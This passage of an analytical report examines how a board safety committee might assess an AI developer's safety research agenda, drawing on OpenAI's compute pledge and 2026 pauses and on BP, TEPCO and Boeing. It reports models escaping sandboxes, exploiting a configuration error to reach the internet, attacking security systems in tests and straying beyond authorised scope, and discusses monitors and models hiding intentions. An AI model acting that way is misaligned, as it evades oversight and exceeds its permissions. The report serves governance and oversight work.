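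| The same, and a second reviewer who copies the first half the time | 65% | 95% | 0.095 × 0.65 ÷ (0.095 × 0.65 + 0.905 × 0.95) | 6.7% |
| The same, but the second reviewer is independent | 30% | 90% | 0.095 × 0.30 ÷ (0.095 × 0.30 + 0.905 × 0.90) | 3.4% |

Bad news is much more informative than good news in this example. If management reported a gap, the chance that one exists would rise from 30% to 72%, because management would rarely report one without a reason. If management reported no gap but the first reviewer found one, the chance would be 69%.

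Suppose instead that management and the first reviewer report no gap, but the second, independent reviewer reports one. The chance of a gap is then 42%, higher than the 30% the committee started with, even though two of the three reports were favourable. A committee that went with the majority would have wrongly lowered its estimate.

All these rates are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If the first reviewer misses half of all serious gaps instead of 30%, her good report lowers the chance from 24% to only about 15%. The committee should repeat the calculation with more pessimistic numbers before it takes much comfort from a good report.

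### Where shared error comes from

Two reports can share an error because they rely on the same data, assumptions or people. The effect is much the same as if one reviewer had copied the other, though outright copying is rare. AI safety has several sources of shared error.

Some outside reviewers have common training, such as the background that Christiano and METR share. People who learned the subject from each other tend to have similar ideas about which problems matter, so they may also overlook the same ones.

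Shared funders, including the developers themselves, can have a similar effect without interfering in anyone's work. If a funder likes one approach, researchers who use it can afford to stay in the field, and some later become reviewers. Researchers who thought the approach was hopeless may have left for other jobs.

The developer's data is probably the most serious source of shared error among reviewers. If a developer gave three assessors the same list of incidents, none of their reports would mention an incident that management had left out. Shared tools can cause the same problem. If an assessor has to analyse its evidence with the developer's models, as OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to do, a blind spot in those models could affect both the company's work and the assessor's check on it.

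Finally, the need for future access gives every assessor a reason to be a little too kind. Adding reviewers tends to average out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share.

Before it hires another reviewer, the committee should ask what he could see that the last one couldn't. A weaker reviewer who uses different data may be more useful than a better one who uses the same data. Suppose an academic critic misses half of all serious gaps and raises a false alarm 15% of the time. If his errors are independent of the last reviewer's, a favorable report from him lowers the chance of a serious gap from 9.5% to 5.8%. That is a larger drop than a favorable report from the more skilled reviewer who copies half the time would produce.

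### Why an interested expert becomes vague

An expert can be unhelpful without lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents a mathematical model of an expert who advises a decision-maker but wants a somewhat different decision. The decision-maker can't verify the advice but knows what the expert wants. In this model, the expert reveals only a range that contains the true value.

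For example, the head of a research line knows how many people it needs, while the board considers every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. The board wants to provide exactly the number needed, but she wants ten more. If the board believed her figures, she would add ten to them. The board would learn to subtract ten, she would start adding 20, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose she says only "fewer than 30" or "30 or more", and the board provides the middle of that range, either 15 or 65 people. If the line needs 20, she would like 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she truthfully says "fewer than 30". If the line needs 40, she would like 50, so she truthfully says "30 or more". If it needs exactly 30, she would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so the two ranges have to meet at 30.

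The more her wishes differ from the board's, the less she can credibly tell it. If she wanted one more person than the board did, she could use as many as seven ranges. If she wanted five more, she could use up to three, and if she wanted 25 or more, the board would learn nothing from her. Crawford and Sobel show that this relationship holds more generally for this kind of advice.

The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who hopes to work with the developer again. If the committee suspects her of adding a couple of points to every mark, it can learn little from her marks, and she may end up writing only that the programme is "broadly sound, with room for improvement". Directors could easily mistake this for balanced judgement. A reviewer with a grudge has the same problem, because the committee may suspect her of marking too low. The committee should therefore look for reviewers who share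 its aim of getting an accurate picture of the agenda.

The model leaves out conscience and reputation. Many experts tell the truth because they think they should, and in a field this small, colleagues would probably notice a misleading report. The model also assumes that nobody can check what the expert says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with models in which experts can withhold information but can't lie about it, because the information is verifiable. Silence can then be a warning, because if a team can measure how many planted attacks its monitor catches but won't give the number, the number is probably bad. The committee should therefore ask for facts its staff can verify wherever possible, and rely on opinions only for questions that facts can't settle.

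### Getting better judgements

Pier's reviewers differed so much in how they turned weaknesses into scores that a committee can get more from reviewers by asking for weaknesses and reasons, without scores. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that conferences score rigour, originality and other qualities separately and decide centrally how to combine them. Applied to a research agenda, this would mean asking reviewers separately about coverage, soundness, resources and timing. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and more structured reviews are more likely to help than trying to change reviewers' behaviour, but they expect only incremental improvements.

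Reviewers should also write down their judgements separately before they discuss them. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes four mock NIH panels that discussed grant applications. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between the panels was −0.05. A committee that heard from only one panel would have thought that the experts agreed.

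Discussion among the reviewers is still useful, since one may have spotted an error that the others missed. They can revise their reports afterwards, as long as the committee receives both versions. Separate reports leave lay directors with contradictions to sort out. The reports are also less independent than they appear if the reviewers have been arguing about the same question at conferences for years.

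The committee can choose reviewers from rival schools, such as one who trusts chain-of-thought monitoring and one who considers it a dead end. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, the philosopher Carole Lee argues that some disagreement between reviewers is appropriate, and very high agreement can be a sign that reviewers are too alike. If both rivals identify the same gap, the committee should take it very seriously. But they may share an assumption that neither questions, such as that the developer's logs are complete. They may also dismiss each other's projects on principle. A compromise between their views is usually a poor solution, because one of them may be right.

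The committee could also pay someone to write the strongest possible case against the agenda. This suits a committee whose reviewers all depend on the company for access, because nobody can blame the author for being critical when that is her job. But she would find something to criticise in any agenda, so the existence of her report is not evidence of a gap. The report is useful only for specific claims that the staff can check. The exercise can also become a ritual in which management politely answers the same objections every year. Hiring a new author each time would help.

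The committee can estimate how often reviewers miss flaws by testing them on questions with known answers. Its staff could collect the records of old experiments in which the company's researchers later found 20 serious flaws, and count how many each reviewer catches. This would replace some of the guesses in the Bayes example with evidence. It could also show whether reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of flaws should together miss about 9% if they work independently, but about 20% if one copies the other half the time.

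With only 20 flaws, however, that difference is about two flaws versus about four, which could easily be luck. Management would have to supply the old records and might choose easy ones. A reviewer who is good at finding mistakes in a finished experiment also may not notice that a whole line of research is missing.

A record of past forecasts is a closer test of the judgement the committee needs. Reviewers would give probabilities for questions that will be settled within a year, such as whether a new monitor will catch at least 90% of planted sabotage attempts by June 1. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the monitor falls short, a reviewer who said 80% scores 0.64 and one who said 30% scores 0.09.

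Management should make forecasts too. Authors at NeurIPS in 2021 typically gave their papers about a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 26% (Beygelzimer and colleagues). A forecast record would soon expose overconfidence on that scale. Distinguishing a good reviewer from a lucky one would take much longer, since ten forecasts a year are too few. The risks the committee cares about most may also be so rare or so severe that the committee can't wait for events to show who was right.

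Averaging several reviewers' estimates reduces random error, but it can hide the most important information. Suppose three reviewers put the chance of a serious gap at 5%, 10% and 60%. The average is 25%, which none of them believes. The third reviewer may be an alarmist, or she may have read something the others haven't. The committee should ask for her reasons, show them to the other two, and then collect new estimates. If she has found a problem that the staff can confirm, the average no longer matters.

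## Acting on the findings

Suppose the committee's staff confirm the worst gap in the invented portfolio. The company needs its research on large groups of agents in nine months, but the five people doing it will need 24 months. The directors could do anything from asking a question to calling a regulator. They should generally choose the mildest response that could close the gap, because stronger ones have greater downsides and depend more on the directors' own judgement of the research.

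### Six responses

| Response | What justifies it | Main cost | How the committee checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a written question | A blank field in a record, or two reports that conflict | A few hours of a researcher's time | Staff compare the answer with internal records |
| Require a reasoned reply by a date | A gap or flaw that staff or a reviewer can document | Several days of management's time | Internal audit later confirms that promised changes happened |
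| Commission an outside replication | An important decision rests on a result that nobody outside has repeated | Fees, computing power and weeks or months of waiting | The assessor reports directly to the committee, including on anything it couldn't get |
| Reserve staff or computing power | An important research line will finish too late, and management's reply doesn't fix this | Other research slows down | Logs of actual use and of refused requests |
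| Make a training run or release depend on a result | The safety case relies on a claim that nobody has established | Delay, idle chips and lost revenue | Someone outside the team compares the result with a target set beforehand |
| Escalate to the full board or a regulator | Management ignores a condition or misleads the committee, or the committee can't stop a serious danger itself | Legal fees, lost trust and less control over what happens next | Minutes record the board's decision, or the regulator confirms receipt |

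Written questions take little effort to ask, but five about each of 40 research lines would require 200 answers, so it is better to ask a few good ones. For example, the committee could ask what the team studying groups of agents will know in nine months, and what the company will do with its agents if that isn't enough.

If the answer is poor, the committee can demand a reasoned reply from management. Management might add people, postpone the use of large groups of agents, or argue that the existing monitors can handle those groups. If it writes only that it takes the problem seriously and is continuing to invest, the committee should send the reply back.

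If management cites its own team's experiment as evidence that the monitors are good enough, an assessor could repeat the experiment with different agents and tasks. Outside experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Repeating one experiment should usually cost far less. Time is the bigger problem, because a six-month replication would leave only three months to act.

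When the committee reserves people or chips, it overrides management's priorities for the first time. OpenAI's committee has no stated power to do this, so it would probably need the full board's support. The reservation should have an end date so that it doesn't continue after the problem is solved.

Making a run depend on a result can be very expensive, but sometimes it is easy to justify. In the small safety case, the chance of serious harm was about 1 in 40 if a model that evaded the monitor could also escape the sandbox half the time. The chance fell to 1 in 400 if the sandbox contained such a model as reliably as any other. Suppose a month's delay costs $50 million and gives the developer enough time to fix the sandbox. The delay lowers the chance of harm by 2.25 percentage points, so it is worth paying for if serious harm would cost more than about $2.2 billion.

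Going outside the company is the hardest response to reverse. Directors owe the company confidentiality, so they need their own lawyer before they approach anyone. OpenAI has duties on catastrophic risks under both California and EU law, so its committee has authorities it can approach. Managers sometimes go to the government themselves. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites a White House official as saying that OpenAI voluntarily told the Trump administration about Astra in August 2026.

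The committee doesn't have to try these responses in order. If a run that relies on an untested claim starts next week, sending a polite question first would waste the time left.

### The 20% pledge

OpenAI's management once promised to reserve computing power for a neglected problem. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people.

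Journalists immediately interpreted this differently. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured for the next four years, while The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described it as a fifth of what the company had that day.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune report, gives the fullest account of what happened next and says the Superalignment team never came close to receiving its share. Kahn spoke anonymously with about six people familiar with the team's work, and OpenAI didn't respond to him. They said the team received its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. The requests that managers turned down were for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. The team still published one paper, on getting a weaker model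 to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew in April 2026, *The New Yorker* later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

That was probably a broken promise, but a source told Kahn that nobody had specified how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible schedules, which the table applies to a first year in which the team gets 2% of the 2023 total. For the last schedule, the table uses one possible split.

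| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Position after a first year at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | A tenth of what OpenAI promised |
| 5% every year | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | Two-fifths of what OpenAI promised |
| Mostly at the end | 1% | 1% | 1% | 17% | Ahead of schedule |

A manager could therefore have told the board that the company was on track, and no director could have proved otherwise from the wording.

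The pledged and reported percentages may also have different denominators. The pledge was for a fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023, a fixed amount. If the company's capacity later grew tenfold, that fifth would be only 2% of the new total. If the reported 1% to 2% is a share of a later, larger total, it is more than 1% to 2% of the 2023 amount.

It is also unclear whose computing power counts towards the 20%. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their computing power too. The 20% became even harder to track in May 2024, when the company folded what remained of the team into its broader research, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024).

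A board could have seen the shortfall with four records:

1. **Denominator.** The chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) that OpenAI had secured on July 5, 2023, by type of chip.
2. **Period.** A minimum number of chip-hours for each quarter until July 2027.
3. **Usage logs.** The chip-hours that each alignment project actually used, adjusted for the speed of the chips, so that old hardware doesn't count as much as new.
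4. **Request log.** Every request for extra capacity, with the date, the answer, the reason and the name of whoever decided.

Directors need the request log to tell whether a team uses few chips because it has nothing to run or because management keeps refusing its requests. With these records, directors could have noticed a shortfall at the end of September 2023 and confirmed it twice before OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

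The logs could also have settled a disagreement among Kahn's sources. Five said the team's problems got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but one said the problems had existed from the start. Before the attempt, the board had an unusual advantage because the team's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, was a director. According to Kahn's sources, he was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it computing power. He left the board after Altman returned and never resumed work at the company. Logs would let a board keep getting information about a team after such a departure.

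OpenAI's recent statements are no more precise. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it continues to "invest aggressively" in alignment research but doesn't give a percentage. The 20% that monitoring adds to computing costs is the running cost of a safeguard and pays for no new research, though a director could easily confuse it with the old pledge. The pledge's four years last until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still deliver most of the promised 20% at the end, but it hasn't published figures that would let an outsider check.

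### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI repeatedly made its training depend on safety work. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In August it slowed Astra's development because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

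OpenAI says these pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many Astra experiments had to wait until staff had moved them to more secure systems. Pauses can also hurt safety researchers, who need the same models. OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment work first, and a committee that orders a pause should ask for the same.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, ten days after saying it wanted more evidence of alignment first. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it explained that it had put new safety and security requirements in place and had held back the larger runs to set higher standards for their training environment. The post also reports some encouraging alignment results. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of cases and Astra never did. But the larger runs were for future versions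 of Astra, which might behave differently, and OpenAI didn't say whether these results were the evidence it had been waiting for.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It then had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet, although OpenAI says it found no easy way for them to do so without its monitors detecting them. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day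 pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI announced this only on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. The company had set the condition for resuming, run the tests and decided that it had passed. That decision may have been right, but a committee should want someone else to check at least the last step.

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision followed concerns from its own researchers, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told CBS News of a trade-off in which the model was less likely than its predecessors to give up on difficult tasks, but also somewhat less likely to stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).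 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later in the autumn.

It is unclear what role the Safety and Security Committee had in these pauses. In 2024 OpenAI promised the committee regular technical reports, so the directors presumably heard about them. But OpenAI doesn't mention the committee in its posts of August 18 and September 1, nor do Beaumont and CBS News in their reports on GPT-6.1 Astra. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested two delays, but these pauses may not have been among them.

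The committee may have ordered the pauses, approved them or learned about them afterwards. If it ordered them, it has real influence over management. If managers acted alone, they deserve credit, but we still don't know what would happen if they and the committee disagreed. OpenAI could clear this up without revealing secrets by stating in each announcement whether the committee had reviewed the decision beforehand.

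The effect on the research agenda is also hard to see. Most of the changes OpenAI described concern sandboxes, monitoring and how it trains its models. The company promised to share more about its alignment research but didn't say whether it had moved anyone to a new research line.

### The case for leaving researchers alone

A researcher could support all of these pauses and still object to a committee moving people between projects, because directors may favor whatever topic is getting attention. In September 2026, a committee would have heard a lot about agents escaping from sandboxes and might have moved half the safety staff to containment. That would have done little to help anyone supervise models whose reasoning is becoming harder to read.

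A reservation can also tie people to a plan that no longer makes sense. In 2023 OpenAI intended to build an automated alignment researcher and warned that its priorities would "evolve substantially". By May 2024, according to Kahn, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Wise or not, that change came from management, so keeping directors away from research doesn't stop its priorities from following fashion.

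Good researchers might also leave if directors tell them what to study, a serious risk in a small field where rival companies would gladly hire them. However, OpenAI had lost nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence by August 2024, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), and there is no sign that an interfering committee was the reason. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team was struggling for computing power. Researchers evidently also leave when management neglects their work.

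The third worry, that directors will reward whatever is easy to report, applies to the 20% pledge. The Superalignment team had about 25 people at the end. If a committee had judged the team by the share of chips it used, the team could have met the target with huge experiments that taught it very little. A reservation of computing power should therefore give a team the right to use it when needed, with no penalty for using less.

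Some evidence suggests that heavy board monitoring discourages ambitious research. *The costs of intense board monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) compared boards that monitored intensely with other boards at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, between 1998 and 2006. It counted a board as monitoring intensely if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three main monitoring committees, which cover audit, pay and nominations.

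The intense boards were better at monitoring. They were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, they overpaid executives less, and their companies reported earnings more reliably. But the companies made worse acquisitions, spent less on research and development, obtained lower-quality patents, and had a lower market value relative to their assets. Faleye and colleagues argue that a chief executive who doesn't feel supported by the board avoids risky projects in favor of routine ones. The harm to company value was greatest where innovation mattered most or the business was complex, which describes an AI developer quite well. *The trouble with too much board oversight*, in which they advise directors, reports that innovation did best when boards concentrated on strategic advice.

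These companies mostly chose their own committee members, so something else about the companies may explain part of the difference. The study also measured commercial innovation, and a safety committee might accept slower progress on a product in return for lower risk. None of the three committees reviewed research. Still, the explanation could easily apply to safety researchers, who may stop trying unusual ideas if they expect directors to punish failure. Companies can reduce this danger by keeping safety committee members off the audit and pay committees.

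### Where questions become methods

A reasonable reply to these objections is that a committee can set questions, minimum resources and deadlines, and leave the methods to researchers. For example, directors would set a date by which the company must be able to detect sabotage by its next model. Researchers would decide whether to read the model's written reasoning, examine its internal activity or use another method. Toner told WBOI, in *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely and that companies are improvising. If she is right, no settled science would justify directors in choosing a method or researchers in refusing to answer questions.

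The committee can influence researchers' choice of methods without meaning to, through its questions, resources, deadlines and targets. Asking "How will we notice misbehaviour that a model doesn't write down?" leaves researchers more choice than asking "How do we keep the chain of thought readable?", which assumes that the company will rely on the chain of thought. If the committee reserves chips but no staff, the team will probably choose large experiments over careful theory. A six-month deadline rules out any method that takes a year, and a target of catching 90% of planted sabotage favours methods that do well on planted sabotage. The committee should show researchers a draft of each question, minimum and deadline, and ask which methods it would exclude.

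Directors should sometimes intervene in decisions they would normally leave to management. Suppose one team wants to reward a model for harmless-looking reasoning, which might teach the model to hide its intentions from every monitor the company uses. The team could meet its deadline while ruining another team's work. The committee may have good reason to forbid the method until an outside expert has examined it. The same applies to an experiment that is dangerous in itself. OpenAI's 2023 plan included deliberately training misaligned models to test whether its techniques would detect them. This is useful research, but directors should know how the company contains those models.

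A method that keeps failing is a more difficult case. The researchers may say they need another six months, as they did six months ago, and they may be right. Doing nothing would leave the committee's question unanswered, but ordering them to try a particular alternative would mean directing the research. The committee could instead reserve a few people for a second team and require them to use a different method of their own choosing. The first team could continue with fewer staff. This still interferes with the researchers' freedom, and a company with only five people on the problem may not be able to divide them. In that case the directors may have to delay the model.

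## What boards in other high-risk industries did with outside experts

No AI developer has published the results of a review of its safety research agenda, so nobody can yet say how well such reviews work. But boards in other dangerous industries have taken outside advice on safety for decades, and investigators have read some of what those boards received. The cases from oil, nuclear power and aviation are mostly about controls. Drug companies are a closer comparison because some of their boards have committees that judge research.

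### BP after Texas City

On March 23, 2005, explosions and a fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had been getting better at personal safety, the prevention of falls, vehicle crashes and other accidents that usually hurt one person. The disaster was a failure of process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once.

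BP's board already had a committee that monitored safety, and management sent it a report every year. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chair, former Secretary of State James Baker, read the reports for 1999 to 2005. In them, management told the directors about three serious incidents at the Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000 and a big outage at Texas City in 2001, and warned that equipment failure remained a high risk. Each year management also described what it was doing about these problems.

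The directors couldn't easily tell whether any of this was working. Managers combined the refineries' figures as they passed them up the company, so the committee never saw a separate figure for Texas City. In the 2002 report, management promised to monitor overdue inspections and leaks, but the later reports contained no figures on either. During those years, leaks increased at BP's Toledo refinery and overdue inspections increased at Whiting. The 2003 report instead gave injury rates and the number of major incidents, which had fallen from 63 to 37. The Baker Panel thought the incident count was a poor measure because process accidents are too rare for a year-to-year change to mean much.

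BP's improving injury rates gave it false confidence. An AI developer's directors could make the same mistake if the model's rate of harmful answers to customers kept falling while its reasoning became harder to monitor.

People lower down in BP knew much more than those at the top. Auditors at the Carson refinery found 62 pressure vessels overdue for inspection in 2002 and 166 in 2005. At Cherry Point, staff had marked a finding about fire-water tests as closed when they had only promised to do the tests. In mid-2005, BP's refining business had 2,378 unfinished safety actions, almost a third of them late. Repeat audit findings don't seem to have reached the top of the company, and BP did not search its old audits for common problems until 2006. A committee should therefore ask for last year's promises alongside this year's results, and have someone check a few of the items management calls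 finished.

The directors also lacked the background to ask better questions. None had experience in refinery operations or process safety, according to the *Recommendations Status Change Summary* from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents. The agency also found that BP executives had told Texas City to cut its 2005 spending by 25% despite three major accidents there the year before.

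BP created the Baker Panel because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged it to. BP chose the 11 members and paid for their work, but let them hire their own staff and consultants and promised them "full and broad access", according to the agency. The panel visited all five of BP's American refineries, surveyed the workforce and sent technical consultants to check the equipment records. It never dealt directly with the directors, but it saw the annual reports they had received and parts of their committee's minutes, so it knew more about what they had read than about what they had asked. The panel concluded that the directors had not made sure that management had an effective system for process safety, though it didn't accuse them of breaking any law.

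The panel also recommended that the board hire an independent monitor for at least five years. In May 2007 BP appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired vice president of the oil company ConocoPhillips who had sat on the panel. PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* reports that he answered to the chair of the board's safety committee, and that the committee would publish a report based on his assessment. This is close to the arrangement an AI developer's committee would want, because he knew the subject, had years to study it and didn't report to the managers he was checking. But he had helped write the recommendations he was monitoring, so he was less likely than a newcomer to notice if one was wrong.

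The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in refining and process safety. BP instead added several directors with relevant backgrounds and used an outside refinery expert to advise the committee, and the agency eventually accepted this arrangement as an alternative. BP also told the agency that the committee now reviewed figures on leaks, fires and overdue inspections, including the numbers missing from its earlier reports.

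On April 20, 2010, less than three years after Wilson's appointment, the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. Wilson's job covered only the five refineries, so he had no responsibility for the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) concludes that BP had developed a robust system for managing risk after Texas City but that Macondo didn't benefit from it. BP was still introducing the system across the company while its engineers planned and drilled the well. In 2008, a presentation to BP's drilling leaders had proposed dividing responsibility for each major risk between BP and its contractors, but BP never did this. The Chemical Safety Board also found that the culture at Macondo focused more on personal safety than on preventing major accidents, the same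 complaint the Baker Panel had made about the refineries.

BP had assigned its outside expert to its refineries, where the previous disaster had happened. A refinery specialist might have been little use on an oil rig, and covering the whole company could have left him no time to study anything properly. But the directors could still have listed the company's worst risks and asked which ones no outsider was examining. An AI developer's committee should do the same.

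After Macondo, BP created a central safety organisation to provide what it called an independent check on safety-critical decisions. The organisation was independent of the businesses that drilled and refined oil, but it was still part of BP.

### TEPCO's foreign advisers

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. In 2008 engineers at the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site, far higher than the plant could withstand. Managers asked an engineering society to study the matter further and did not build new defences in the meantime. Japanese courts have spent years examining what the company's top executives knew and should have done.

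TEPCO could truthfully have told its board that it was studying the tsunami risk. A director would still have needed to ask when the study would end, what result would make the company build a wall, and how the plant would stay safe until then.

TEPCO at first defended its preparations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Tokyo Electric Power didn't act on safety issues before tsunami* reports that in October 2012 the company admitted it could have reduced the damage by following international standards more closely and diversifying its power and cooling systems. TEPCO released this statement after the first meeting of the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee, a new group of outside advisers.

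TEPCO's board had set up the committee a month earlier, with five members from Japan and abroad (listed in World Nuclear News' *Advisory committee reports on Tepco's self-assessment*). Dale Klein, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, led it, and his deputy, Lady Barbara Judge, had chaired the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The committee monitored the internal task force that was reforming the company and advised the board directly, but the board could reject its advice. It planned to meet every two months, according to Eco-Business' *TEPCO established in-house groups for nuclear reform*.

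Klein criticised TEPCO in public. In December 2012 he said that at first accurate information had been hard to get and the company hadn't taken responsibility for the accident, Claims Journal (2012) reported. He thought this had changed, but that TEPCO still underestimated how hard reform would be. Later he complained that its poor communication was undermining the work of its own staff, according to NucNet's *Committee Criticises Tepco on Safety Reforms and Communications*. He also wanted a separate organisation to clean up the plant, he said in an interview for Eco-Business' *Tepco advisers urge separate entity to decommission plant*. In 2014 TEPCO created a dedicated clean-up division with its own president, but kept it inside the company.

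The committee's later reports were more favourable. In one, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, it praised TEPCO for removing spent fuel from one of the damaged plant's buildings and for communicating with people overseas, but asked for more work on contaminated water. In January 2019 it reviewed TEPCO's assessment of its own governance, training, communication, safety culture and internal oversight. At the next meeting it looked at what TEPCO had done about the committee's proposals, JAIF reported. BP's board committee would have benefited from similar follow-up before 2005.

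A review that begins with a company's self-assessment can easily miss whatever the company has missed. In April 2021, Japan's nuclear regulator barred TEPCO from moving fuel at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which stopped it from restarting the reactors there. An employee had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card, and some of the plant's intruder detectors had been broken for more than a month. Five advisers had reviewed the company's internal oversight two years earlier, and that oversight should have found the broken detectors. The advisers met only occasionally, so they had little chance of finding a broken detector themselves.

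On August 27, 2026, TEPCO's board voted to disband its Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee at the end of September because the committee had "fulfilled its objectives and role" (*Disbandment of the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee*, 2026). After 14 years, the committee's work may well have been done, but the board it advised made that decision, which leaves room for doubt. An AI developer could avoid this doubt by agreeing in advance on the conditions for ending an assessor's work and letting the assessor say publicly whether the company has met them.

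Nuclear companies also review each other. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 after Chernobyl. Both send teams that include staff from other companies' plants to observe how a plant runs, and they repeat these visits whether or not anything has gone wrong. The reviewers are hard to fool because they do similar work. They also have a reason to be strict, because an accident at one plant can lead governments to close the others.

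INPO has sometimes used this position forcefully. In 1987, US regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year, INPO told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its corporate culture needed major changes, and the company's president and chairman soon left. But peer review has limits. The reviews are mostly confidential, so the public can't judge them. TEPCO was a member of WANO long before the tsunami, and reviewers from the same industry may share its assumptions, such as how high a wave to prepare for.

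Researchers from one AI developer could in principle review another's safety agenda in the same way. They would understand the problems better than almost anyone, but AI developers compete much more directly than two power stations hundreds of miles apart. A reviewer might take away ideas worth billions of dollars, and the reviews would raise antitrust concerns. METR has begun a comparison across companies that provides some of the same benefit with less risk.

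### Boeing's committee and the FAA's panel

In August 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing's board created a safety committee led by a retired admiral, Edmund Giambastiani. On the board's recommendation, Boeing also had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of each business, who were responsible for sales and schedules.

Congress ordered the larger outside review in a 2020 law that required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to appoint a panel of experts. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* lists representatives of NASA, the FAA, labour unions, airlines and other manufacturers among the panel's members, along with independent engineers. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It reported to the head of the FAA and to Congress, so it didn't work for Boeing's directors, and Boeing's managers couldn't end its work.

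The expert panel also had far more contact with ordinary employees than a board normally does. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews and met employees at six company sites. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

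The panel found that senior managers and other employees had very different views of Boeing's safety culture. Some interviewees doubted they could report a problem without suffering for it. Boeing's written procedures followed international guidance, but they were complicated and constantly changing. Employees at all levels knew too little about the company's safety measures. A director who read only the procedures would have thought Boeing was doing well.

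One of the panel's findings applies almost directly to AI. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf whether aircraft meet its rules. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference, which the panel thought was an improvement, but it warned that managers could still punish them through their salaries or by ranking them low when the company chose whom to furlough. A rule that lets an AI developer's researchers speak to directors would have the same weakness if their managers still set their bonuses. The committee's staff could check each year whether researchers who had spoken to the committee fared worse than their colleagues.

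The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, and said it was tracking each one (FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)). The panel gave Boeing six months to write an action plan with dates. The FAA, which has power over Boeing, therefore checks whether the company has kept its promises, though this doesn't prove that Boeing became safer.

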